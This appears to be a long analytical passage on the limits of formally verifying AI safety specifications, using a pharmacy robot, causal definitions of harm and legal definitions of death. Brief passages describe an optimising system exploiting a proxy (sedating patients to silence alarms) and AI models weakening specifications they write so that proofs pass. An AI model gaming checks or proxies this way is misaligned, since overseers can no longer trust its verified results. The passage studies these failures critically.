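The designers begin by choosing which variables to include, and they leave most things out. In Smith's example of a program that doses drugs, the model would include a patient's weight and ignore their taste in music. It might make the absorption rate proportional to weight, to body surface or to something more complicated. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, consider a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic and suspect that nobody could even define all the relevant variables of its surroundings. An open-textured word makes the choice harder still, because which variables matter depends on which cases the word covers, and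 that is not yet settled for cases nobody has imagined.

Next, the designers need a rule for filling in the variables. The patient whom a drug has made content but unambitious has a normal pulse and normal blood tests, and the nurses write that the patient is cheerful. A sensible rule for computing health(x) from these might give 0.9, which is above the cut-off of 0.5, so Harmed(x) is false. The engineer who wrote the rule, perhaps years before the drug existed, has unknowingly decided whether the drug harmed the patient, a question on which fully informed doctors may disagree.

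Some situations fit no state. The variable "item" holds a chemical compound or "none". Suppose a supplier sends capsules of living yeast engineered to make morphine after a patient swallows them. Yeast is not a compound, so no value of "item" describes the capsules. Software seldom halts when this happens. If it records "none", the predicate Illegal is false, and the robot is allowed to hand the capsules to anyone.

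Something similar happened on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles on their way to the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals, which the system's designers had not foreseen. Smith argues that a proof of correctness would probably not have prevented the alarm, because the specification would have rested on the same model as the program. This was an omission rather than a case of open texture, since the moon is clearly not a missile. The yeast is harder to deal with because, even after the engineers add it to the model, they have to decide whether "controlled substance" covers an organism that makes a controlled drug.

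### Two situations, one state

When the abstraction map assigns the same state to two situations that deserve different verdicts, no predicate can be right about both. To prove this, let α be the abstraction map and let V(w) be the verdict, true or false, that a situation w deserves. A predicate P is right about w if P(α(w)) = V(w). If α(w₁) = α(w₂), then P(α(w₁)) = P(α(w₂)), so P must be wrong about one of the two situations whenever V(w₁) ≠ V(w₂).

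1. Suppose that w₁ and w₂ have the same state s, so α(w₁) = α(w₂) = s.
2. Suppose that they deserve different verdicts, so V(w₁) ≠ V(w₂).
3. P is a function on S, so it returns the single value P(s) for both situations.
4. P(s) equals only one of V(w₁) and V(w₂), so P is wrong about the other situation.

The proof assumes only that the state determines P's value. It therefore applies to a one-line formula, to a thousand pages of clauses, and to a neural network that takes the same variables as input. Conversely, if all situations that share a state deserve the same verdict, the predicate that gives each state its shared verdict is always right. Whether a perfect predicate on S exists therefore depends on the map and the verdicts, not on how well anyone writes P.

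Suppose the robot gives a patient her prescribed heart medicine, which leaves her with a slight tremor in one hand. Her health falls from 0.8 to 0.7. In one version, she gave up the violin years ago and barely notices the tremor. In the other, she is a professional violinist and loses her job. All six variables have the same values in both versions, yet many people would say the medicine harmed only the working violinist. Harmed is false in both versions with the cut-off at 0.5, and true in both if the hospital raises the cut-off to 0.75.

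The hospital can add a seventh variable that records what patients need their hands for. This separates the two versions, but someone has to notice the problem first. Open texture can also create such problems later, in a model that had none when it was finished. For example, the contented patient has the same state as many patients who are simply well. While it is unsettled whether the drug harms people, the predicate misclassifies neither. If the hospital later decides that the drug does harm them, the two kinds of patient need different verdicts, but every predicate on S gives them the same verdict and so is wrong about one of them.

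A more detailed model would solve only part of the problem. If no two physically different situations shared a state, the proof above would not matter, because physically identical situations presumably deserve the same verdict. But the contented patient would still be an undetermined case, and P would return a value where V has none.

### Sound abstraction

Engineers who verify chips and programs have a precise version of the same condition. A chip may have too many states to check, so *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) groups its concrete states into a smaller number of abstract ones. In that paper, a formula "respects" the grouping if, within each group, it is either true in every state or false in every state. *Predicate Abstraction* (Kroening) explains that when a formula is true in some of a group's states and false in others, the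 abstract state may be labelled with neither the formula nor its negation.

The smaller model can move from one group to another whenever some member of the first can move to some member of the second. It therefore includes everything the real chip can do, and often more. This makes the abstraction sound, meaning that if the formulas respect the grouping and every run of the smaller model satisfies a rule, every run of the chip satisfies it too.

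The reverse can fail, because the abstraction can allow behaviour that the real system does not. Suppose a traffic light goes from red to green to yellow and back to red, and an engineer groups green and yellow together as "go". Because green can turn to yellow, the abstract light can move from "go" to "go", and it can repeat this for ever. A check of the rule that the light always turns red again then reports a violation that cannot occur in the real light. The method of Clarke and colleagues detects that no real run matches the reported violation, splits the group and checks again. On a Fujitsu chip design of about 10,000 lines, it found a subtle error after three rounds of refinement.

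Dalrymple and colleagues want to apply this idea to the physical world. They rank world models from level 0 to level 5, and level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. Their definition lets the map assign several abstract states to one concrete state, which could help with doubts the designers know about. If the designers cannot say whether a piece of cultured human brain tissue counts as a human, they can map the concrete state containing it to one abstract state where it is a human and another where it is not, and require the verifier to prove the robot safe in both.

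Sound abstraction repairs the loss of detail about how things behave, because the detailed and simplified models are both mathematical and a computer can compare them to find the group of states that needs splitting. The word "harm" has no detailed model to compare with. A sound abstraction of physics would ensure that the simplified model allows for everything the particles in a patient's body might do, but it would not determine which arrangements of particles amount to a harmed person.

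### Erring on the safe side

Over-approximation means deliberately including more than is strictly possible or forbidden. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for it in world models where feasible, and also suggest "conservative" predicates, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary. In the pharmacy, Harmed could be true after any fall in health. The predicate would still have to be wrong about one of the two versions of the violinist's story, but the designers would have chosen the less serious mistake.

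A formal specification can sometimes avoid the difficult word. Seshia and colleagues point out that it is hard to specify what it means for a car's vision system to recognise a human, but easy to require that the car keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves, so nobody has to define "pedestrian". This works because a car can do its job without touching anything. A pharmacy robot, however, dispenses medicines that are meant to change people's bodies, and many useful medicines make patients worse in some respect for a while. A predicate that counts every such change as harm would forbid chemotherapy. Seshia and colleagues expect a similar problem with over-approximate models of traffic, which would produce so many false bug reports that verification would be useless in practice.

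Designers also have to know whether counting a doubtful entity as human is the safe choice, which depends on the rule. It makes the robot more cautious under the rule "do not harm a human", but less cautious under a rule that lets the robot give morphine only to humans with prescriptions. The designers would need a broad predicate for the first rule and a narrow one for the second. They can write both for the brain tissue, which they have thought about, but they cannot check that the broad predicate is broad enough for entities they have not imagined.

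### What the error bound counts

The framework's bound for a model that may be wrong, (1 − ε)ⁿ, shrinks quickly as the robot keeps working. For small ε, it is close to e^(−εn), where ε is the error rate and n is the number of steps. If ε is 0.0001, the bound falls from 90% after one day to about 37% after ten days, when the robot has taken 10,000 steps and εn equals 1. To keep the bound at 99.99% for those ten days, ε would have to be about one in a hundred million.

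These numbers describe wrong predictions, and the violinist's case involves none. The model may have correctly predicted that her health would be 0.7. If every prediction is that accurate, ε is zero and the bound is 1, yet she still loses her job. The bound limits how often the robot breaks the formal specification, which permits what happened to her.

Undetermined cases cause a different problem, because ε is the probability that the real situation corresponds to a state the model had ruled out. Suppose the model predicts that an entity is not human, and neither the established use of "human" nor the facts settle whether it is. Then nothing settles whether the prediction was wrong, so ε has no definite value.

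One could count every undetermined case as an error and include the frequency of such cases in ε, but someone would have to estimate that frequency. If the robot has taken 10,000 steps without meeting such a case, a standard calculation gives 95% confidence that the rate is below about three in 10,000, provided that future steps resemble past ones. But no record of births before egg donation would have predicted how often doctors would meet a child with two candidates for "mother". Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, and they advise designers to assume it will.

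### Why optimisation pulls a proxy away from its concept

A hospital that cannot measure harm may use a proxy, such as silence from the bedside alarms. On most nights the alarms are silent because the patients are well. But heavy sedation also keeps a pulse steady, and a monitor that someone has switched off makes no noise. These other causes are normally rare because nobody is trying to keep the alarms silent. A system that searches for the easiest way to keep them silent will choose sedation over good care if sedation takes less work. The correlation between silence and patients being well depended on what usually caused the silence, and the search changes those causes.

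Economists know this as Goodhart's law, which Dalrymple and colleagues quote in its popular form as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It can happen without an extreme strategy. Suppose each option's proxy score is its true benefit plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean zero and the same standard deviation. Among options with a score of u, the average true benefit is u/2, so on average half of the apparent gain from searching for high scores is error.

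The framework's specifications have a maximum, which offers a partial defence. A system can satisfy a specification completely, and Dalrymple and colleagues intend this to relieve the pressure to optimise. Once a robot has met its ceiling on alarms, it gains nothing by making the ward quieter. But the hospital will also want the robot to be fast and cheap to run, and a search for the cheapest policy that satisfies the predicate will tend to find whatever the predicate wrongly permits.

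Smith gives the example of a program that must split a number C into factors A and B, with the specification A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, with a valid proof of correctness. If the programmer rules out 1 as a factor, the program can return −1 and −14. The intended concept is exact, so this is a drafting error. With "harm", drafting errors and open texture are both present, and the search can exploit either.

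Such errors occur in real verified software. *DafnyCert* (2026) reports that researchers found faults in the specifications of three formally verified distributed systems. They disabled the removal of duplicate requests with a small patch, and the program still passed verification. The risk grows when an AI model writes the specification as well as the code. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) notes that the proof then certifies whatever specification the model wrote, and that weakened specifications appear in practice.

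*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), by contrast, found no systematic cheating when language models translated 303 logical reasoning problems into a formal language and proved the answers. When the models gave a definite answer, they were right 94–98% of the time. Logic problems have exact answers, though, and the paper warns that a valid proof does not guarantee a faithful translation.

### Nine formal versions of the same law

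If formal definition removed indeterminacy from a text, competent formalisers should arrive at equivalent formulas. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, tested this with ten provisions of EU law, including parts of the data protection regulation and the AI Act. They had nine leading language models turn each provision into a tree of yes-or-no conditions joined by logical operators, with a legal conclusion at the top. Each of the 90 trees is a complete formal definition because it gives an answer for every combination of inputs.

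Each of the ten provisions had nine trees, which makes 36 pairs per provision and 360 in all. A language model matched the conditions that meant the same thing in different trees. For each pair, a logic solver then searched for every combination of shared conditions for which the two trees gave opposite results. The researchers set aside 56 pairs with too little in common to compare. Of the other 304, only about half were logically equivalent.

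How closely two trees matched had almost no correlation (+0.09) with how many disagreements the solver found between them. An expert comparing two formalisations by eye could therefore easily miss where they disagree. Vernie and Grabmair reduced the disagreements to 148 representative ones and had a language model turn them into short stories that a lawyer could judge.

In one story, the maker of a system that infers people's race from their faces sells it to the police. Article 5 of the AI Act bans such systems, with an exception that mentions law enforcement. Four models' trees exempted any police use. Four others exempted it only if the police had acquired the data lawfully, and under those trees the system was illegal. The ninth model's tree did not contain this choice. Human commentators also disagree about how to read the clause.

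This is good evidence that formalising a text fixes an interpretation without showing that it is the right one. It is weaker evidence about open texture. The dispute over Article 5 is about the structure of a sentence, which is a matter of ambiguity, not open texture. Another story, about an unfair clause in a gym contract, arose because one model made a plain mistake. The models also saw only the bare provisions, without the guidelines and case law that a lawyer would consult, so some of the disagreement was probably avoidable. But the comparison takes the answers to the yes-or-no conditions as given. Somebody would still have to decide whether a real system "infers race", and nine people might disagree about that too.

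### Verified law with the hard questions left open

Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, argue that legal AI can be formally verified despite open texture. They propose that a language model translate law into a formal language and that a small, separate program check the result. One of the two kinds of guarantee they offer is for rules that leave no room for judgment, where the system proves that the answer follows from the formalised law. Their example is the German rule for deadlines, under which a period of one month from 31 January ends on the last day of February.

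The checker guarantees less when a question is open-textured. To decide whether the US Congress may regulate an activity because it affects interstate commerce, a court considers five factors, including whether the activity is "economic in nature". The checker ensures that the argument addresses all five in the right order and draws valid conclusions from the answers. The language model supplies the answers, with written reasons that a lawyer can dispute.

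The proposal handles open texture by keeping it out of the proof. Whether something is "economic in nature" becomes an input to the formal system, so the guarantee no longer depends on how anyone defines the phrase. This is useful in law, where a judge or an opposing lawyer will examine the inputs. The pharmacy robot's drug rule could have the first kind of guarantee. Its harm rule could have only the second, a proof that something considered whether each patient would be harmed and that the robot acted on the answer. Nobody would review the reasons for those answers as a judge or lawyer would, because the robot takes 1,000 steps a day.

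Heydari and Leowald also expect the open-textured part of law to shrink as courts decide more cases. They draw on the philosopher John Horty, who holds that a precedent ranks the reasons on each side. Suppose a court has banned mopeds from a park because their speed endangers pedestrians, even though people ride them for fun. A later court must then ban motor scooters that pose the same danger. But the precedents don't settle whether an ambulance may enter, because no court has yet weighed an emergency against any other reason. Precedent can therefore settle more and more of Hart's doubtful cases, but it leaves Waismann's open because they involve considerations that nobody has weighed before.

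They concede that the checker will verify a wrong conclusion if the formal rule is wrong, and they propose to reduce this risk with worked examples, automatically generated tests and review by lawyers. They have not yet compared such a system with ordinary legal AI.

### Dickson's critique and the framework's reply

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) rejects the idea of strong guarantees about the physical world, arguing that proofs apply to systems of symbols. Engineers formally verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but the proof covered only the program's internal workings. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk, so even a perfect proof would not have reduced the other four-fifths.

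Dickson thinks the threats people most fear from AI are too complicated to model. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a minimal cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to do its damage. Even with a proof, a buyer could not easily confirm that their machine is the one the proof describes.

Some of this is overstated. As one reader objected, proving that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain listed pathogens does not require a simulation of the human body, and Dalrymple and colleagues propose such a machine. The list of pathogens plays the same role as the drug schedule. Dickson also predicted that AI would give major help with modelling only once it was superintelligent, if at all. That now looks less likely, because general-purpose models have improved faster than even the Safeguarded AI programme expected.

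Dalrymple and colleagues' general reply, that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, also applies to Dickson's critique. They add that an AI system can carry out dangerous plans reliably only if the world is predictable enough to plan in. If it is, people should also be able to model it accurately. This is a fair reply to Dickson's doubts about prediction, but a model good enough for an attacker's one plan may be too narrow to rule out every other plan.

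Only one of Dickson's examples concerns meaning. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context, and he asks whether that counts as misinformation. Even a perfectly accurate simulation would not settle this. The framework's reply partly applies to such cases, because every safety method has to classify them somehow. Human judges and language models also encounter situations that their words do not cover.

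A formal predicate classifies every state before anyone has seen the situation. The monitor for failed predictions that the framework recommends would detect some strange situations, but not the violinist's, where every variable has the value the model predicted. People who judge a case as it arises can consider facts that no designer thought to include. The officers who met to assess the Thule missile warning decided it was a false alarm after considering that the system was new, that international tension was fairly low and that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time.

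## Can "harm" be written as a formula?

The pharmacy's predicate Harmed compares a patient's health with an arbitrary cut-off and ignores what made the patient ill. Philosophers have tried for decades to define harm without reaching agreement. In 2012 the philosopher Ben Bradley called the notion "a Frankensteinian jumble" and recommended replacing it. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern respond that earlier definitions relied on causation but never defined it formally, and they offer one that does. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Halpern, adopt it in an appendix as "an appealing starting point" for safety specifications.

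### A definition built on causes

A causal model consists of variables and equations. Factors outside the model set the values of some variables, and one assignment of these values is called a context. The equations determine the other variables. An intervention replaces the equation for a variable X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged. Solving the equations again gives what would have happened if X had taken the value x.

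Beckers and colleagues add an outcome variable O, a utility function u and a default utility d. The function u scores each possible outcome from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) for the person concerned. The default d is on the same scale, and Dalrymple and colleagues describe it as the expected or normal utility in the situation.

The definition of harm rests on a definition of cause by Halpern and Judea Pearl, which Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, call perhaps the most prominent current one. On this account, X = x rather than X = x′ causes O = o rather than O = o′ if three conditions hold:

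- AC1: X = x and O = o both actually happened.
- AC2: There is a set W of variables, possibly empty, such that O would have been o′ if X had been x′ and the variables in W had kept their actual values.
- AC3: X contains nothing superfluous. If it consists of several variables, no smaller group of them would do.

An action X = x then harms a person in a given context if there are an alternative x′ and outcomes o and o′ that meet two conditions:

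- H1: u(o) < d, so the person ends up below the default.
- H2: X = x rather than X = x′ causes O = o rather than O = o′, and u(o) < u(o′).

The action strictly harms the person if a further condition holds:

- H3: u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome that would have followed x′ with nothing else held fixed.

H3 excuses actions that do some damage but prevent something worse.

### An allergic patient

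Suppose a patient brings the robot a prescription for an antibiotic, and the pharmacy stocks two suitable ones, A and B. The patient is allergic to A, but nobody knows this. X stands for what the robot hands over.

| X | Outcome for this patient | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | The infection clears, but an allergic reaction puts the patient in hospital | 0.3 |
| B | The infection clears | 0.9 |
| Nothing | The infection lasts another fortnight | 0.6 |

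The hospital sets the default at 0.8, roughly how well such patients normally are a week after their visit. The robot hands over A.

1. The patient's utility is 0.3, which is below 0.8, so H1 holds.
2. An intervention that sets X to B, with W empty, changes the outcome to one with utility 0.9. AC3 holds because X is a single variable. The robot's choice of A rather than B therefore caused the worse outcome, and H2 holds.
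3. Nothing was held fixed in step 2, so o″ is the same outcome, with utility 0.9. This is above 0.3, so H3 holds too.

The robot has strictly harmed the patient, although nobody could have foreseen it, because the definition does not consider blame. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), a companion paper by Beckers and colleagues, measures the harm by subtracting the actual utility from either the default utility or the alternative's utility, whichever is lower. Comparing with B gives 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and comparing with giving nothing gives 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. The harm is the larger figure, 0.5.

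A verifier must finish before the robot acts, so it needs a probability for each context. If one patient in 1,000 has the allergy and the robot never asks about it, each handover of A has a one in 1,000 chance of causing harm, which is ten times the ceiling the hospital set for a whole day.

### Comparison with a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a default action instead of a default utility. They ask how much better off the person would have been if the system had taken the default action ā instead of its actual action a. In context x, with actual outcome y, the harm is

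h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action might have had. For the allergic patient, the harm is 0.3 if the default is to give nothing, 0.6 if it is B, and zero if it is A itself.

Beckers and colleagues object to the last of these. If clinical guidelines recommend A, A is the obvious default, yet the reaction plainly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a point of comparison, not a standard of good conduct, and that testing whether A did harm means comparing it with no treatment.

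The two definitions give different results for the example that opens Richens and colleagues' paper. A disease kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, but doctors prefer treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it. With "no treatment" as the default action, treatment 1 has an expected harm of zero and treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered untreated.

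Beckers and colleagues' definition allows a comparison with any available alternative. Treatment 2 would have saved four-fifths of the 20% of patients who die on treatment 1, so treatment 1 harms 16% of patients. By the same reasoning, treatment 2 also harms 16%, which removes the doctors' reason for preferring treatment 1. A modeller can restore that reason by excluding the other treatment from the alternatives. That suits a regulator who wants to know whether a drug is dangerous, but it would be odd for a robot that could give either drug.

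Counterfactual comparisons in general can run into problems when there are more than two options. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives an example with three tuberculosis treatments in which B is less harmful than A, C is less harmful than B, but C is more harmful than A. Counting how many patients do worse can produce such a circle. Suppose a third of patients do best on A, then B, then C; another third do best on B, then C, then A; and the rest do best on C, then A, then B. Then two-thirds of patients do worse on B than on A, two-thirds worse on C than on B, and two-thirds worse on A than on C.

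Sawant and Stensrud propose defining harm in terms of expected utility, which always gives a consistent ranking. But if survival is all that matters, treatments 1 and 2 have the same expected utility, so this definition cannot explain why doctors prefer treatment 1. Richens and colleagues instead avoid the circle by weighting each loss by its size. They prove that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its gain in expected utility over the default. So if two treatments each serve as the other's default, the one with the higher expected utility is always less harmful.

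### What outcome data can establish

Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, so statistics about outcomes do not determine how much harm it does. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out what they do determine when observers can watch an AI system's decisions and results but cannot see its world model. They assume that the system correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the setting where people have observed it, and that each outcome is either a success or a failure. The harm of a decision, as the system's own model represents it, is the probability that the decision fails where a baseline decision would have succeeded. If the decision succeeds with probability p and the baseline with probability p₀, the limits are

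max{0, p₀ − p} ≤ harm ≤ min{p₀, 1 − p}

The printed theorem has different limits, max{0, p + p₀ − 1} and min{p, p₀}. These are correct for the probability that both decisions succeed, but not for harm. If both always succeed, the harm is zero, but the printed lower limit is 1. The limits above follow from the expression for harm in the paper's proof.

For treatments 1 and 2, p is 0.8 and p₀ is 0.5, so the harm of each is between 0 and 0.2. The true values are 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. Data from more patients would not narrow the range, because for every value within it there is a causal model that fits the data perfectly.

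Outcome data alone could show that the robot stays below the hospital's ceiling of one in ten thousand only if fewer than one patient in ten thousand did badly with the robot at work, or if almost none would have done well without it. Neither is true of a hospital, so the verifier has to rely on the equations of a causal model, which outcome statistics cannot fully confirm. Bellot and colleagues hope their results will help justify work on designing world models.

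Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. They prove a result about objectives that depend only on the context, the action and the outcome, such as a reward learned from human feedback. For any such objective, if the user's preferences depend to some degree on outcomes, there is a change in the environment after which a system that maximises the objective may choose strictly harmful actions, even if it can retrain. An objective can avoid this by including what would have happened otherwise.

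### What the modeller has to supply

Somebody must decide whose utility to use before the formula can be applied. Beckers and colleagues usually use the utility of the person affected, but they allow exceptions, such as using the parent's utility when a parent refuses a child ice cream. In the pharmacy, a patient in pain might rate a strong opioid at 0.9, while the doctor, thinking of dependence, rates it at 0.4. Both rate a milder drug at 0.7, and the default is 0.6. The opioid harms the patient according to the doctor's ratings but not the patient's.

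The default can also reverse a verdict. Suppose a diner leaves no tip. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, a sensible default includes one, so the diner harms the waiter, but in much of Europe it doesn't, so the diner does no harm. Beckers and colleagues, who discuss this example, give no general method for choosing the default d. A careless or dishonest developer could set it to 0, and then nothing would count as harm, because no utility is below 0.

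Whether an action counts as harm also depends on which alternatives the model includes. In another of their examples, a self-driving car finds a stationary car ahead and steers into a safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob, less than a collision with the stationary car would have. The manufacturer's model contains only two actions, hitting the fence and not intervening, and on that model the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob says the car could have alerted him and he would have swerved to safety. If the model includes alerting Bob as a third action, and he would in fact have swerved to safety, the car strictly harmed him.

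Finally, the formula must specify when the outcome is measured. Chemotherapy might reduce a patient's utility from 0.6 to 0.3 after a week, but after five years the patient might be at 0.7 instead of dead. A specification that covers only the first week would count the treatment as harm and miss an addiction that takes months to develop.

### Failing to benefit and pre-empted harm

A good definition should distinguish harming people from failing to benefit them. In a standard example, Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but few people would say Batman harmed him. Beckers and colleagues get this right by setting the default to Robin's utility without clubs. They would set a higher default if Robin were a caddy who had received a set every season.

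The difference is more serious in a hospital. A robot that withholds a diabetic patient's insulin does what the idle robot in the pharmacy's specification would have done, so it meets that specification. If the default utility were instead that of a diabetic who has insulin, withholding it would count as harm.

Richens and colleagues give a counterexample to this approach. Alice decides not to give Bob her golf club, and Eve robs him, which she would not have dared to do if he had been holding it. To count the robbery as harm, the default has to be higher than Bob's utility after the robbery. But then Alice's decision also counts as harm, since giving Bob the club would have prevented the robbery. A separate default for each person's actions would solve this, but somebody would have to choose more numbers.

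Pre-emption occurs when one cause of harm acts before another can. Suppose that at noon the robot gives a patient a dose that permanently damages the patient's hearing. A nurse, misled by the same faulty record, would otherwise have given the same dose at one o'clock, with the same effect. The patient would have lost their hearing even without the robot's mistake, so a simple counterfactual test finds no harm. AC2 allows the modeller to hold the nurse's action at its actual value, "no dose". The patient would then have kept their hearing if the robot had not given the dose, so the robot harmed them.

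In their appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues reduce the definition of cause to the simple test, which loses this advantage. The pharmacy's specification still catches the mistake because it compares the working and idle robots at every moment, and at half past twelve only the working robot's patient is deaf. It would miss the mistake if the nurse had been about to act within the same time step of the model.

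Holding variables fixed can also lead to a verdict of harm where there seems to be none. In an example from Richens and colleagues, an officer does not try to save a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier. But if the modeller imagines a rescue while holding fixed that the second sharpshooter did not fire, the soldier lives. The officer therefore counts as having harmed the soldier, who would have died either way. Richens and colleagues deal with both kinds of case by choosing which causal paths to include. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom to choose the verdict.

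### People who would not have existed

Choices that determine who will exist raise the non-identity problem. Suppose a woman asks for a fertility drug while another medicine is still in her body. The robot could tell her to wait two months, but it hands over the drug. She has a child with a painful condition, and the child's utility is 0.4. If she had waited, she would have had a different, healthy child.

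To apply the formula to this child, the modellers must assign a utility to the outcome in which the child never exists. If they assign 0, the robot did no harm, because the child's actual utility of 0.4 is higher. But 0 is meant to represent the worst outcome for somebody, and never existing may not be an outcome for anybody. The modellers could instead apply the formula to "the woman's first child", whoever that turns out to be. Waiting would then have raised the utility from 0.4 to perhaps 0.9, so with a default of 0.8 the robot did harm.

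The pharmacy's specification, extended to cover the pregnancy and birth, would also count the child as harmed if the child's health is 0.4. If the robot stays idle, the child never exists and so cannot be in a harmed state. The specification would therefore count the robot as harming every child in poor health whose parents had used the drug, even if no healthier child had been possible.

### An injury nobody had listed

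The outcome variable O has a fixed list of values. Suppose a new antibiotic clears the infection but destroys the patient's ability to recognise faces, an outcome that isn't on the list. The nearest value is "the infection clears", with utility 0.9, so H1 fails and there is no harm under the formula. Everyone would agree that the patient has been harmed, so this is an omission. The modellers can correct it by adding the outcome with a low utility.

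The drug that leaves patients content but without their former ambitions is a harder case. The modellers can add this outcome too, but they must also assign it a number. A patient might rate such a life at 0.2 before taking the drug and at 0.95 afterwards. People normally judge whether a treatment harmed someone by that person's own wishes, which presupposes that the treatment did not create those wishes. This drug makes that presupposition false, as egg donation did with the presupposition behind the word "mother".

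Open texture differs from a disagreement about values. When a doctor ends the life of a patient in great pain, people who know all the facts still disagree about whether the doctor harmed the patient. Beckers and colleagues represent this dispute as a choice between two defaults. Each side has an answer and thinks the other is mistaken. In a case of open texture, a doctor with settled values and all the facts may have no answer, because neither those values nor past use of "harm" covers the case. Both problems can affect the same case, and people with firm views about authenticity or pleasure may have a ready answer about the contented patient.

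The two problems need different remedies. Dalrymple and colleagues want collective deliberation to set the risk criteria in a specification. A legislature could debate euthanasia and choose a default before anyone switches the robot on, but it cannot choose a utility for an outcome that nobody has yet described.

### Are explicit parameters a gain?

Defenders of both definitions see the need to choose these parameters as an advantage. Richens and colleagues compare harm with the effectiveness of a drug, which also makes sense only relative to a baseline, such as a placebo or an older drug. Beckers and colleagues argue that people cannot properly debate whether harm occurred without an explicit causal model. Their self-driving car example supports this, because the formula reduces a dispute about the word "harm" to the question of whether the car could have alerted Bob in time. The system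 allows drivers ten seconds to react, and the car would have crashed in eight, so the parties at least know what to investigate.

The formula may be hard to apply in practice. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether harm occurred is computationally intractable in general, though they expect most useful models to be small enough to check every possibility. Richens and colleagues doubt this, because even a simple model of drug doses has infinitely many possible actions. Dalrymple and colleagues call applying the definition in a complex world model "to put it mildly, a challenge". Other researchers leave harm undefined and train a system to estimate its probability.

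Richens and colleagues' own measure has given useful results on real data. They took a published model of how patients respond to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, and compared each dose with no dose. A dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%. A search for the most effective dose would have missed this trade-off. But the utility in this example is the reduction in symptom severity, so a side effect that left the symptoms unchanged would not count as harm.

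## How have legal definitions of human life and controlled drugs coped with unforeseen cases?

Some of the definitions legislators have written for a living human and a controlled drug are now decades old, so they offer a rough idea of how long a safety predicate might last and who would have to revise it. Definitions of human life have mostly failed in the way "mother" did, when an invention separated things that had always occurred together. Drug laws have also had to contend with chemists who deliberately look for gaps in them.

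### The end of a human life

For most of history, doctors declared people dead when their heartbeat and breathing had stopped for good. The rule worked because the heart, lungs and brain fail together. A brain without oxygen dies within minutes, and a person whose brain has stopped working cannot breathe. Mechanical ventilators, which spread through hospitals in the 1950s, could keep a patient's body warm and heart beating after the brain was destroyed. Under the old rule the patient was alive, but many doctors doubted it, and no further examination could settle the matter. The same problem would have arisen in the pharmacy robot's model, which infers health(x) partly from the pulse.

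In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that doctors should also declare death when a patient is in an irreversible coma, with no responses, no reflexes and no breathing without a ventilator. It argued that such patients were a burden on their families and on hospitals, and that the old criteria caused controversy over organ transplants. The committee called its proposal a new criterion, and its arguments were reasons for adopting one rather than discoveries about what "dead" had always meant.

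Most US states now follow the Uniform Determination of Death Act of 1980. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for the states, developed it with the American Bar Association, the American Medical Association and a presidential commission on medical ethics (Bernat, 2023, *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act*). Under the Act, a person is dead after either the irreversible loss of circulation and breathing, which was the old test, or the irreversible loss of "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem", which was added to it.

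The drafters justified the second test by the scientific premise that the brain keeps the body working as a whole, so the rest of the body dies soon after the brain does. According to *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary from the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, this was wrong, and biological life can continue for years after a diagnosis of brain death. The loss of the brain and the death of the body had seemed inseparable in 1980, but long-term intensive care has kept some bodies alive after the brain was lost.

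The Act's brain criterion also differs from what doctors check in practice. The Hastings Center reports that about half of patients diagnosed as brain-dead still have a working hypothalamus, a part of the brain that helps control how concentrated the urine is. Strictly speaking, these patients have not lost all functions of the entire brain. The Act leaves the choice of tests to "accepted medical standards", and doctors do not normally test for the hormones involved. Scientific American notes that no country requires them to. The Act's formula and the procedure for evaluating it therefore give different results for about half of patients diagnosed as brain-dead. In a world model, the corresponding fault would lie in the abstraction map, and no proof about the formula would reveal it.

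The word "irreversible" causes another difficulty, because whether a loss is irreversible depends on what people are able to reverse. In 2022 researchers at Yale restored functions in the hearts, lungs and brains of pigs that had died an hour earlier, according to Advisory Board (2022), a health-care research firm. *The Uniform Determination of Death Act is Being Revised* (2022) reports that the people revising the Act were considering whether to replace the word with "permanent".

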